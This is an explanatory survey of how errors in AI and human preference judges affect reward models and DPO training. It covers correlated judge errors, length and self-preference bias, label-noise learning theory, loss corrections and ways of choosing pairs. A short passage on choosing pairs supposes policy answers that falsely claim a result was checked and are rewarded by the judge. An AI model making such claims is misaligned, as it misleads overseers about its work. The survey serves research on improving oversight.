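If two judges each accept 10% of false claims, both will accept the same false claim 1% of the time if their errors are independent, 3.3% if their errors have a correlation of 0.26, and 4.2% if the correlation is 0.36. Gorbett and colleagues found average correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them when they read the verdicts from the models' internal activations. But pairs from different families still both accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With a second way of reading the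 activations, pairs from different families did slightly worse.

The problem may grow as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more on wrong answers, even after accounting for developer and size. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend across 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

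Pooling judges can still help. In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues used three small models to choose among ten answers written by a 72-billion-parameter model. The average score over five benchmarks was 53.7 when the small models took a majority vote, compared with 52.0 to 52.7 when each judged alone and 53.1 when the 72-billion-parameter model judged its own answers. A method that also removed contradictory preferences raised the panel's score to 57.0 and the large judge's to 55.0. The paper's mathematical guarantee assumes independent errors, but the benchmark gains do not depend on that assumption.

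Condorcet's theorem fails in a more basic way when every judge sees the same misleading evidence. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that shared evidence is normal in courtrooms and many expert panels. If that evidence is misleading, adding jurors does not correct the error. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) see a general tension between the theorem's two premises, independence and competence. For example, on a preference pair whose worse answer looks better, judges might vote independently but each be right less than half the time. The majority is then wrong more often than a single judge.

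### Two judges with the same accuracy

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic graders, calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. An error is systematic if it depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error, but not a random one.

Suppose two judges compare the same 1,600 pairs of answers. The longer answer is better in 1,200 pairs and the shorter one in 400. Judge A errs at random on 25% of pairs. Judge B always picks the longer answer.

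| | Pairs | A is right | B is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is better | 1,200 | 900 | 1,200 |
| Shorter answer is better | 400 | 300 | 0 |
| All pairs | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

Both judges are 75% accurate. Suppose a reward model trained on either judge's labels can detect both quality and length, and adds a bonus $a$ to the better answer's score and a bonus $b$ to the longer one's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better answer wins with probability $\sigma(a+b)$ if it is longer and $\sigma(a-b)$ if it is shorter.

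In A's data the better answer wins 75% of the time in both rows. The only solution is $a=\log 3$, or about 1.1, and $b=0$. Random errors make the quality bonus $a$ smaller than it would be with perfect labels, but better answers still score higher, whatever their length. In B's data the better answer always wins when it is longer and always loses when it is shorter. The length bonus $b$ therefore keeps growing as long as training continues, and soon outweighs any bonus for quality.

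On new pairs in which length is unrelated to quality, the reward model trained on A's labels picks the better answer every time, while the one trained on B's labels does so half the time. More data strengthens the first model's preference for better answers and the second's preference for longer ones. Repeated labelling doesn't correct B's errors either. A majority vote of 101 independent judges like A would be right on practically every pair, but a vote of 101 copies of B would still be right on exactly 1,200.

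A's advantage depends on the learner being able to recognise quality. A learner that could see only length would also learn from A to prefer long answers, because A picks the longer answer in 1,000 of the 1,600 pairs. It would learn the same preference from perfect labels, which favour the longer answer in 1,200 pairs. Training on B's labels could still improve a policy for a while if the policy's answers are too short.

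Most real judges fall between the two. A judge that decides half the pairs by quality and half by length is right on all 1,200 pairs in the first row and on 200 of the 400 in the second, for an accuracy of 87.5%. The better answer wins only half the time when it is shorter, so $a$ must equal $b$. This judge is more accurate than A, but training on its labels gives length as much weight as quality.

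A repeated error does this kind of damage only if it favours one answer over the other. *Beyond Binary Preferences* shifted its labels consistently and found hardly any change in the reward model's accuracy. Consistent errors did more harm in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025), which trained a model to predict people's ratings from the scores of several judges. Simulated raters who consistently scored too high or too low hurt the predictions more than raters who added random noise. The model had to predict the ratings themselves, so consistent errors did not cancel as they would in a comparison of two answers.

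Fixed datasets offer some evidence that adding more labels does not remove repeated errors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models from very large preference datasets, found that adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to a smaller starting set brought almost no improvement. Adding filtered and corrected pairs steadily improved the reward model, so it could still learn from more data. Purely random errors would not explain this, although the unfiltered pairs may also have covered less useful prompts.

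### Length and self-preference in real labels

Real judges have some of Judge B's bias. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 preferred longer answers more than people did. The bias varies between models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested judges on answers padded with extra text. Two Gemini models and a Llama model favoured the padded versions, a Claude model leaned towards the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all of them preferred the complete one at least 88% of the time. A panel that mixes these judges might cancel some of the length bias, but a panel of only Gemini and Llama models would keep it.

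*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park et al., 2024) showed that models trained with DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs learn to produce longer responses. Adding a length penalty to the training objective improved win rates by up to 20% in comparisons that controlled for length.

Answers may get longer after DPO even if the judge didn't prefer length, though. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) traces part of the effect to DPO itself, which adds up a term for every token, so a difference in length between two answers can distort their implied rewards. The proposed fix compares equal numbers of tokens from each answer. In a human evaluation, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 70.0 before preference training, 72.0 after ordinary DPO and 78.2 after the modified version.

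Judges also favour answers that resemble their own. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was right 51% of the time and the smaller Qwen model 41%. For all nine judges, models more similar to the judge tended to get higher scores, even after controlling for accuracy.

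Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied how this bias passes from one model to another. On each of two datasets, they trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to act as a judge using GPT-4's verdicts and written explanations, and a second copy using GPT-3.5's for the same pairs. In comparisons between GPT-4 and other models, people preferred GPT-4's answer 62.8% of the time, while the judges trained on GPT-4's verdicts and explanations preferred it about 75% of the time.

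On pairs of answers in which GPT-4 had deliberately written the worse one, the models taught by GPT-4 were right 18% and 25% of the time, depending on the dataset, and those taught by GPT-3.5 were right 27% and 31% of the time. All four did far worse than guessing, so GPT-4's preference for its own answers can explain only part of the failure. On two ordinary benchmarks, the models taught by GPT-4 were more accurate by 0.5 to 5.3 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at those benchmarks would have chosen the more biased judge.

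Liu and colleagues then kept only the pairs that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had labeled the same way. The gap on the deliberately flawed answers shrank from 8.7 to 5.0 points with one dataset and grew from 6.1 to 7.3 with the other. Since the two models' labels were identical on these pairs, much of the bias must have come from GPT-4's written explanations. DPO uses only the labels, so a policy trained that way may inherit less of the bias.

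## What learning theory says about wrong labels

Whether a judge's errors average out depends on how they relate to the examples. Learning theorists have studied this since the 1980s with noise models, assumptions about which labels can be wrong and how often. These range from the mildest, where every label has the same chance of being wrong, to the harshest, where an adversary picks the errors to do as much damage as possible.

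### Random flips

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied a learner that has to find the correct yes-or-no rule among $N$ candidates. Their example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching every traveller for a while. Each search has the same probability $e$ of giving the wrong result, independently of the other searches. Researchers call this random classification noise, and $e$ is the flip rate.

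Suppose a candidate rule is wrong about a share $d$ of travellers. It disagrees with the search result when the rule is wrong and the search right, or the other way round, so its rate of disagreement is

$$d(1-e)+(1-d)e = e+(1-2e)\,d$$

The correct rule has $d=0$ and disagrees with a share $e$ of the noisy labels. If $e$ is below one half, every other rule disagrees more often. With enough examples, the rule that best fits the noisy labels is therefore the correct one.

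To be sure, with probability $1-\delta$, that the best-fitting rule is wrong about at most a share $t$ of cases, it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{2}{t^2(1-2e)^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

examples. The factor $1-2e$ is the signal $2q-1$ of a judge with accuracy $q=1-e$. Angluin and Laird's official wants a rule that is right 80% of the time, and wants to be 98% sure of getting one. With 1,000 candidate rules, the official needs about 900 travellers if 10% of the searches go wrong and about 3,600 if 30% do. The number of rules matters much less, because it appears inside a logarithm. A million candidates instead of a thousand would raise the 900 to about 1,440.

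With preference pairs, even correct labels are partly a matter of chance, because people disagree. If $p$ is the probability that a person prefers the first answer, and the judge flips a share $e$ of the labels, the first answer wins with probability

$$p(1-e)+(1-p)e = e+(1-2e)\,p$$

This is above one half exactly when $p$ is, so the better answer stays the better one, but the strength of the preference changes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between the two rewards equals the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The table shows how the preference changes for a pair whose true log-odds are 2, which means that 88% of people prefer the first answer.

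| Flip rate | Log-odds in the noisy labels | Pairs needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.42 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.99 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.63 | 6.25 times |
| 40% | 0.31 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.15 | 100 times |

Flipped labels shrink large differences more than small ones. At a flip rate of 30%, the log-odds can never exceed 0.85, however clear the choice. Suppose answer A beats B with true log-odds of 2, and B beats C with 2 as well. A should beat C with log-odds of 4, but the noisy labels give 0.63, 0.63 and 0.81 for the three pairs. No set of rewards produces those three values, so a reward model can only approximate them. It will still rank the three answers correctly but put them too close together.

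The same shrinkage makes DPO change the policy less. With $\beta=0.5$, an exact fit to clean labels for A and B multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by 55. With 30% of the labels flipped, it multiplies the ratio by only 3.5.

### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

A trainer who knows the flip rate can undo this shrinkage. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to correct almost any loss function for random flips, and Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, applied the idea to preference training. Let $L$ be the DPO loss for a pair as the judge labelled it, and $L'$ the loss for the same pair with the label reversed. The corrected loss is

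$$\hat L = \frac{(1-e)\,L - e\,L'}{1-2e}$$

Its average over many flips equals the loss on the correct label. Write $C$ for the loss on the correct label and $W$ for the loss on the wrong one. The judge gives the correct label with probability $1-e$ and the wrong one with probability $e$, so the numerator averages

$$(1-e)\big[(1-e)C-eW\big]+e\big[(1-e)W-eC\big]=(1-2e)\,C$$

and dividing by $1-2e$ leaves $C$.

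In the earlier example of 17 × 6, the partly trained policy had a loss of 0.511 when the judge chose "102" and would have a loss of 0.916 if the judge chose "112". With $e=0.3$, the corrected losses are 0.207 and 1.220. Their average, weighted by 70% and 30%, is 0.511, which equals the loss on the correct label.

The correction removes the bias but makes the results vary more, because each label has a larger effect. Ordinary DPO multiplies the push from each pair by a weight between 0 and 1, which falls as the policy comes to agree with the label. The corrected loss adds $e/(1-2e)$ to that weight, or 0.75 at a flip rate of 30%, whether the label is right or wrong. For policies with a simple mathematical form, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that corrected DPO needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs as ordinary DPO with clean labels, the same factor as in the table.

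They tested the method on IMDb film reviews. A GPT-2 model continued the openings of reviews, and a sentiment classifier, serving as the true standard, decided which continuation was more positive. They then flipped 40% of the labels in 10,000 training pairs. After 1,000 steps, the policy's reviews scored an average of 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.99 with the corrected loss, as high as with clean labels. A simpler remedy, conservative DPO, adds $eL'$ instead of subtracting it, and scored only 0.83. This test favors the corrected loss, because the flips were of exactly the kind it assumes. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, with an assumed flip rate of 10%, the advantage was smaller. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model improved its win rate by 51.2% over its starting point with the corrected loss, compared with 45.8% with ordinary DPO.

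In practice nobody knows the flip rate exactly. If the trainer assumes $\hat e$ and the first answer wins a share $s$ of the noisy labels, the corrected loss pulls the policy towards the probability

$$\frac{s-\hat e}{1-2\hat e}$$

For the pair with true log-odds of 2 and 30% flips, $s$ is 0.652. Assuming a flip rate of 30% recovers the true probability of 0.88. Assuming 20% gives 0.75, or log-odds of 1.12, which is an incomplete correction but better than none. Assuming 35% gives slightly more than 1, which no probability can match, so the loss keeps pushing the policy towards ever greater confidence. Any assumed rate below one half preserves the direction of the preference, but guessing too low is safer than guessing too high.

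A common way to estimate the flip rate overestimates it for preference labels. Angluin and Laird take the lowest disagreement rate among all candidate rules, which works when every example has one correct label. With preferences, even the best rule disagrees with some unflipped labels because people differ, and the estimate counts those disagreements as flips. Both Natarajan and colleagues and Chowdhury and colleagues instead suggest trying several rates and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. The held-out labels are noisy too, but random flips do not change which of two rules agrees with the labels more often.

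### Flip rates that depend on the correct label

A judge that accepts or rejects single answers usually makes one kind of error more often than the other. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect answers that it accepts. If an answer is correct with probability $p$, the judge accepts it with probability

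$$\text{FPR}+(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,p$$

Likelier answers still get accepted more often as long as TPR exceeds FPR, so the labels rank answers correctly. The cut-off moves, though. A classifier that imitates the judge accepts an answer when the expression above exceeds one half, which happens when

$$p>\frac{1/2-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

If the judge accepts 60% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones, the classifier trained on its labels accepts only answers that are at least 80% likely to be correct. If the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones, the cut-off falls to 20%. Training on more data does not move the cut-off back to 50%.

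A trainer who knows the two rates can correct the loss as before, with $\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$ in place of $1-2e$. Natarajan and colleagues also prove that giving the two labels different weights is enough. For the strict judge, an acceptance should have a weight of 0.65 and a rejection 0.35, because many of the answers it rejects are correct. Their methods reached over 88% accuracy on artificial data with 40% of the labels corrupted.

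Position bias in preference data is an error of this type. Suppose a judge errs on 10% of pairs when the better answer comes first and on 40% when it comes second. If the developer randomizes the order of each pair and doesn't use that order in training, every label has a 25% chance of being wrong, and the bias becomes random noise.

### Flip rates that vary between examples

Judges also find some pairs harder than others. The Massart noise model lets the flip rate vary from example to example in any pattern, as long as it never exceeds a limit $e_{\max}$ below one half. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) describes an equivalent version in which an adversary controls a random share $e_{\max}$ of the labels and can flip any of them.

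The correct rule still disagrees with the fewest labels, since every label is more likely to be right than wrong. According to *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025), finding it takes essentially the same number of examples as with clean labels, as long as $e_{\max}$ stays well below one half. The difficulty is finding it in a reasonable amount of computing time.

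Most of this work concerns halfspaces, which are rules that compute a weighted sum of features and output yes if the sum is above a threshold. A reward model is a rule of this kind if training adjusts only its last layer, because it scores the first of two answers higher whenever a weighted sum of the differences between their features is positive.

With random flips, a learner can find a good halfspace by minimising a suitable convex loss, which has no false minima. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos prove that under Massart noise, whatever convex loss the learner uses, the halfspace that minimises it may do no better than guessing, even if no example lies close to the boundary. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex, so the result covers reward models of the kind just described. However, it concerns the worst possible data, and ordinary preference data may be far from that.

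Before 2019, nobody knew a fast method that could learn even simple "or" rules to 49% error under 1% Massart noise, where each label has at most a 1% chance of being wrong. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos found one that brings the error close to $e_{\max}$, the upper limit on that chance. It minimises a convex loss, keeps the resulting rule only for examples far from its boundary, where its error is low, and repeats the process on the remaining examples.

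The early methods needed many examples. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number to about $1/(\gamma^2t^2)$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\gamma$ is the smallest distance of any example from the boundary and $t$ is the allowed excess error. The best earlier method that also produced a single halfspace needed $1/(\gamma^4t^3)$. The new algorithm goes through the examples one at a time and gives more weight to those near its current boundary. Even with uneven noise, it needs no more examples than the best known methods for purely random flips.

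These methods have a weaker guarantee, though. The learned rule will disagree with at most a share $e_{\max}+t$ of the noisy labels. If every label is flipped at random with probability $e_{\max}$, the correct rule disagrees with a share $e_{\max}$ of them, so a rule that meets the guarantee can make almost no real mistakes. But if the flip rate can reach 10% on some examples and averages only 2%, a rule that disagrees with 10% of the labels meets the guarantee even though it must be wrong about 8 to 10% of the examples.

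Better algorithms probably can't close this gap. In *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022) prove that no fast method can get the error much below $e_{\max}$, up to a constant factor, even when the correct rule disagrees with almost none of the labels. Their proof assumes that Learning with Errors, a problem used in cryptography, takes close to exponential time to solve. Like the other results here, theirs allows the examples to have any distribution. Researchers had already found fast methods that come close to the best possible error when the examples are spread evenly over a sphere.

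### Errors chosen by an adversary

If the adversary can also choose which labels to flip, learning becomes much harder. There is strong evidence that no fast method for learning halfspaces can do noticeably better than guessing, even when the best halfspace fits nearly every label.

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, went further and let the adversary replace the examples as well as their labels. They prove that, for almost any set of candidate rules, no learner can guarantee an error below $t$ unless the share of corrupted examples is less than

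$$\frac{t}{1+t}$$

The learner can reach 90% accuracy only if at most 9.1% of its examples are corrupted, and 99% accuracy only if less than 1% are. More data or computing power does not raise these limits.

The proof uses two situations that look identical to the learner. Suppose there are three kinds of answer, U, V and W, and two candidate rules. Both rules call V good, but the first calls U good and W bad, while the second calls W good and U bad. If the first rule is correct, 90% of the good examples are V and 10% are U, and the adversary replaces one good example in eleven with W. Of 110 examples labelled good, on average 90 are then V, 10 are U and 10 are W. If the second rule is correct, 90% of the good examples are V and 10% are W, and the adversary inserts U instead, which produces the same numbers. The learner can only guess between the rules, and if it guesses wrong, it has an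 error of 10% on the good answers.

Learning is possible below the limit. Kearns and Li show that the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels is accurate enough if the corrupted share is less than a quarter of the allowed error, although finding that rule may take a very long time. If labels are flipped at random instead, a learner can reach any accuracy at any flip rate below 50%.

### Networks that memorise wrong labels

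The positive results above assume a learner that cannot fit every label separately. Angluin and Laird's learner chooses from a fixed list of rules, for example, and Chowdhury and colleagues limit the size of the policy's parameters. A large neural network has no such restriction in practice. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave the images in a standard dataset completely random labels, and ordinary image classifiers still learned to reproduce the training labels perfectly, although what they learned was of no use on new images.

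The same year, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues reported in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* that a network could recognise handwritten digits with over 90% accuracy when trained on 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues' labels contained no information about the images, while in the digit data the correct label was still the most common one. Among images of a given digit, about 10.9% of the labels were correct, and each wrong digit made up about 9.9%.

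Networks also tend to learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions. Correct labels that share a pattern all push the network in the same direction, while random errors push in scattered directions. Once the network has learned the pattern, however, the wrong labels gain influence. In DPO, the weight on a pair is 0.5 at the start of training. When the policy favours the better answer with log-odds of 2, a correctly labelled pair has a weight of 0.12 and a wrongly labelled one 0.88. If 10% of the labels are wrong, their share of the total weight rises from 10% to 45%. A flexible policy can then reduce its loss by memorising the wrong labels one by one, so trainers often stop before this happens.

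Correcting the loss does not prevent memorisation and may encourage it. Because of the added term $e/(1-2e)$, where $e$ is the flip rate, the corrected loss keeps pushing the policy to become more confident in a pair's label, right or wrong, even after the policy fits it. Conservative DPO does less well against random flips on average, but it stops pushing once the policy's confidence in a label reaches $1-e$, which is 70% for a flip rate of 30%.

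Experiments that deliberately flip labels give only partial evidence on how much this matters for language models. In the film review test, ordinary DPO with 40% of labels flipped scored 0.93 after 200 steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 from step 600 onwards. The best score came first, which is consistent with early stopping helping. But at 16 pairs per step, training had used only 6,400 of the 10,000 pairs by step 400, so repeated exposure to the same wrong labels cannot explain the drop.

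The 2026 reward-model experiment in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, described earlier, fits the theory fairly well. Replacing three quarters of the labels with random ones flips about 37.5% of them, because half of the random labels are right by luck. By the formula, the dataset is then as useful as one a sixteenth its size with no flipped labels. That was still enough for a reward model to do much better than guessing.

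In *Triple Preference Optimization*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) swapped the chosen and rejected answers in half or all of 40,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. When they swapped all of them, the DPO-trained policy's scores fell to zero on sets of school mathematics problems and difficult user requests. The policy had learned to prefer the worse answer, which the labels now consistently favoured. The paper presents this as sensitivity to noise, but a complete swap contains no randomness. Randomly swapping half the pairs leaves no information in the labels about which answer is better. Neither condition tests error rates between 10 and 40%, where most real judges fall. The paper's proposed method held up better, partly because it also trained on a separate, uncorrupted set of good answers.

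### When a judge is usually wrong about some kind of pair

All the favourable results assume some limit on how errors depend on the examples. Under random noise, every label has the same chance of being flipped. Massart noise allows that chance to vary, but it must stay below one half on every example, which is much stricter than requiring an average below one half.

Angluin and Laird give a small example of what can go wrong when the error rate differs between kinds of item. The correct rule labels both kinds of item "yes". The first kind makes up 10% of the data, and 60% of its labels are wrong. The second makes up the other 90%, and 48% of its labels are wrong. Overall, 49.2% of the labels are wrong. A rule that labels the first kind "no" and the second "yes" disagrees with only 47.2% of the labels, so a learner that picks the best-fitting rule will choose the wrong one, and more data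 will make this more certain.

Even a fairly accurate judge can have this problem. Suppose it mislabels 5% of ordinary pairs and 60% of difficult pairs, which make up a tenth of the data. Its overall accuracy is 89.5%. The correct rule disagrees with 10.5% of its labels, but a rule that is correct on ordinary pairs and always picks the worse answer in difficult ones disagrees with only 8.5%. Correcting the loss for an average flip rate of 10.5% doesn't help, because the correction doesn't change which label is in the majority for each kind of pair.

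Most of the judges in Mukherjee and Sitaram's study crossed this threshold on adversarial pairs. A policy trained on such labels can avoid the error only if something else leads it to the better answer, such as a pattern learned from other pairs or knowledge it had before training.

Evidence also suggests that error rates vary in less extreme ways. Afzali and colleagues found that policies trained on only the 30% of pairs their small judges were most confident about did better than policies trained on all of the judges' labels. If every pair had been equally clear and equally likely to carry a wrong label, throwing away 70% of them would only have wasted data. The pairs they kept may have had fewer wrong labels, larger differences in quality, or both.

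A developer cannot tell from overall accuracy whether a judge's flip rate stays below one half everywhere. To check this, the developer needs correct labels for each kind of pair on which the judge might fail, including kinds that are rare in the test set but common among the policy's answers.

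## Choosing which pairs to learn from

A judge that gets close calls wrong may still get clear ones right, so its accuracy depends on which answers it has to compare. A developer can have the policy write several answers to each prompt and pair only those likely to differ clearly in quality. The judge's labels can then be right much more often than they would be on random pairs.

### The best and the worst of eight answers

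Take again the simple case in which a judge's scores are true quality plus independent noise and both follow a normal distribution, now with a correlation of $c=0.5$ between scores and true quality. On scales with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an answer with score $s$ has true quality

$$q = c\,s+\sqrt{1-c^2}\;\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an error with a standard deviation of 1, independent of the score and of the errors on other answers. If the scores of two answers differ by $g$, the one with the higher score is really better with probability

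$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{c\,g}{\sqrt{2(1-c^2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. This judge is right 58% of the time when the scores differ by 0.5, 66% when they differ by 1, 79% at 2 and 89% at 3.

The scores of two random answers differ by 1.13 on average, and averaging the formula over all such pairs gives an accuracy of 67%. If the pair is instead the highest- and lowest-scored of eight answers, the scores differ by 2.85 on average and the label is right about 86.5% of the time. Choosing from four answers would give 79%, and choosing from sixteen would give 92%. A majority vote would need about ten independent judges to raise accuracy from 67% to 86.5%. Choosing the pair from eight answers also increases the average true difference in quality between the chosen and the rejected answer, from 0.56 standard deviations to 1.42.

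This requires extra answers, since the eight used for one pair could have formed four separate pairs. The bigger risk is that the judge's errors may not be independent, as the method assumes. Suppose the judge's scores also have a correlation of 0.5 with length, and length is unrelated to quality. The same formula then applies to length, so the judge chooses the longer answer in 67% of random pairs and 86.5% of best-versus-worst pairs. The labels therefore favour longer answers as often as they favour better ones.

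The increase is even larger for rare flaws. If one answer in ten contains a false claim that the result was checked, and the judge always gives such answers its top score, the claim appears in 19% of the chosen answers when the pairs are random. It appears in 57% when the chosen answer is the highest-scoring of eight.

### A very small model as the labeller

In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2025) tested how small a labeller can be. They trained a language model with 125 million parameters on half of 100,000 human-labelled pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. This model labelled the other half. Policies with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters learned from its labels, first by imitating the chosen answers and then through DPO. A separate reward model scored the policies' answers.

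At all four sizes, these policies scored slightly higher than policies trained on human labels for the same pairs, with 4.84 against 4.63 for the smallest policy and 6.91 against 6.69 for the largest. Larger labellers made little difference. For the smallest policy, labels from a 1.3-billion-parameter model gave 4.78 and labels from an 8-billion-parameter model gave 4.91. Labels from GPT-4, which was given instructions but not trained on the dataset, gave 4.52.

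Yet the small model agreed with the human label on only 60.6% of pairs. Tao and Li examined the disagreements by training the smallest policy, which scored about 2.2 before any training, on different subsets:

| Training pairs | Agreement with human labels | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, small model's labels | 60.6% | 4.84 |
| All pairs, human labels with random flips | 60.6% | 3.91 |
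| Only pairs where the small model agreed with people | 100% | 4.78 |
| Only pairs where it disagreed, with its own labels | 0% | 4.01 |
| Random pairs, human labels reversed | 0% | 1.53 |

Random flips did far more harm than the small model's errors, although both left the same share of labels in agreement with people. The reward model's scores for the training answers help explain why. With human labels, the chosen answer scored an average of 1.52 points above the rejected one. With the small model's labels, the gap was still 1.23 points, whereas random flips at the same rate would have reduced it to about 0.32. Where the small model agreed with people, the chosen answer scored 2.27 points higher on average. Where it disagreed, its choice scored only 0.36 points lower on average than the human choice. The small model therefore erred mainly on close pairs, where a wrong label does little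 damage. In 44% of the disagreements, the small model's choice received the higher score, so some of them were probably human errors.

The policy trained only on the disagreements still improved, from 2.2 to 4.01. Much of that gain probably came from imitating the chosen answers in this subset, which scored 5.17 on average, far above what the policy could write before training.

There is better evidence that the small model's labels match human labels than that they beat them. When Tao and Li repeated the experiment with the smallest policy over five random splits of the data, the averages were 4.81 and 4.67, with reported variances of 0.12 and 0.14. The 0.14 difference between the averages is well within that variation. GPT-4 also judged direct comparisons on 100 prompts per policy, and the policies trained on the small model's labels won about half the time.

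### Weighting pairs by confidence

If a labeller errs mostly on close pairs, the gap between its two scores indicates which labels to trust. Afzali and colleagues used this gap to weight each pair in what they call confidence-weighted preference optimization. Their labeller is a small language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score. They multiply the DPO loss for each pair by

$$C = 2\left(\sigma(s_w-s_l)-\tfrac12\right)=2p-1$$

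where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the labeller's scores for the chosen and rejected answers, and $p$ is the probability that the labeller assigns to its own choice. A tie gets a weight of 0, a choice made with 75% confidence gets 0.5, and one made with 95% confidence gets 0.9. This is the signal $2q-1$ from the averaging calculation, with the labeller's confidence in place of its true accuracy. If the labeller has a habit such as favouring long answers, it may be most confident when it is wrong, and the weights will then increase the influence of those errors.

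The weighted method used human labels for 20% of the helpfulness and harmlessness data, and only to train the labeller. Its win rate over the policy's starting point was 70.3%, compared with 69.7% for ordinary DPO on all the human labels.

A difference of 0.6 points between single runs means little, especially since another comparison in the same paper gives 71.9% and 72.7% for policies trained on all the human labels. In that comparison, which used 30% of the labels, the weighted method did better in seven of eight cases, by 1.0 to 12.3 points. It did worse, by 2.0 points, on the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data with the smaller of the two policies.

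Weighting also did better than keeping only the most confident 30% or 40% of pairs. It scored higher than the better of these two cut-offs in all six comparisons, usually by less than 4 points. But the weights need to come close to zero for uncertain pairs. When they never went below 0.5, the average score dropped from 72.7% to 69.4%.

Afzali and colleagues' measure of success makes the comparison with human labels harder to interpret. Each policy first imitated the answers its own labeller chose, so it can score well partly because its starting point was worse.

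### Pairs in which neither answer is good

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) removed the judge and labeled answers by the size of the model that wrote them. They began with Tülu 3, an openly published training recipe. In its preference stage, 22 models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, write answers to about 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scores the answers at a cost of about $10,000. An 8-billion-parameter policy then learns from the resulting pairs through DPO. Geng and colleagues kept the policy and the prompts but took every chosen answer from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and every rejected answer from a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

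The policy's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 data. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged only 57.5. But the policy had learned from human-written and GPT-4o answers at an earlier stage, so the result doesn't show that a whole training process can work without strong supervision.

Labelling by size is in effect a weak judge that never reads the answers. Its labels matched GPT-4o's on 80.5% of the pairs. A policy trained on GPT-4o's labels instead averaged 62.9, slightly lower than with the size rule. The difference came from a benchmark that penalises length, where the policy trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer and scored 29.9 instead of 36.1. On the other ten benchmarks, the average was 66.2 with GPT-4o's labels and 66.1 with the size rule.

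On the MATH benchmark, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote the chosen answers scored 63.1, while the policy scored 31.2 before training, so the policy could simply have learned from a better model there. A pair of Llama models gives a cleaner test on school mathematics, because the larger one, with 3 billion parameters, was no better than the policy. It solved 75.7% of the problems and the policy solved 76.0%. After DPO with the larger model's answers as chosen and a 1-billion-parameter Llama's answers as rejected, the policy solved 81.5%. When the policy imitated the larger model's answers instead, it dropped to 70.3%.

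Imitation makes the chosen answer more probable, so the policy moves towards that answer's level. DPO makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, so the policy can keep moving in the direction that separates them, even past the chosen answer's level. Geng and colleagues showed this by counting bold section headings in a Llama model's answers. The model originally wrote 5.9 headings per answer on average. After imitating answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. It wrote 1.1 when the labels were reversed, and 6.1, close to its original average, when both answers had three headings.

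The model learned from the pairs that more headings were better, but not how many were too many. If only one of the two answers has a flaw that the judge rewards, DPO can exaggerate that flaw in the same way.

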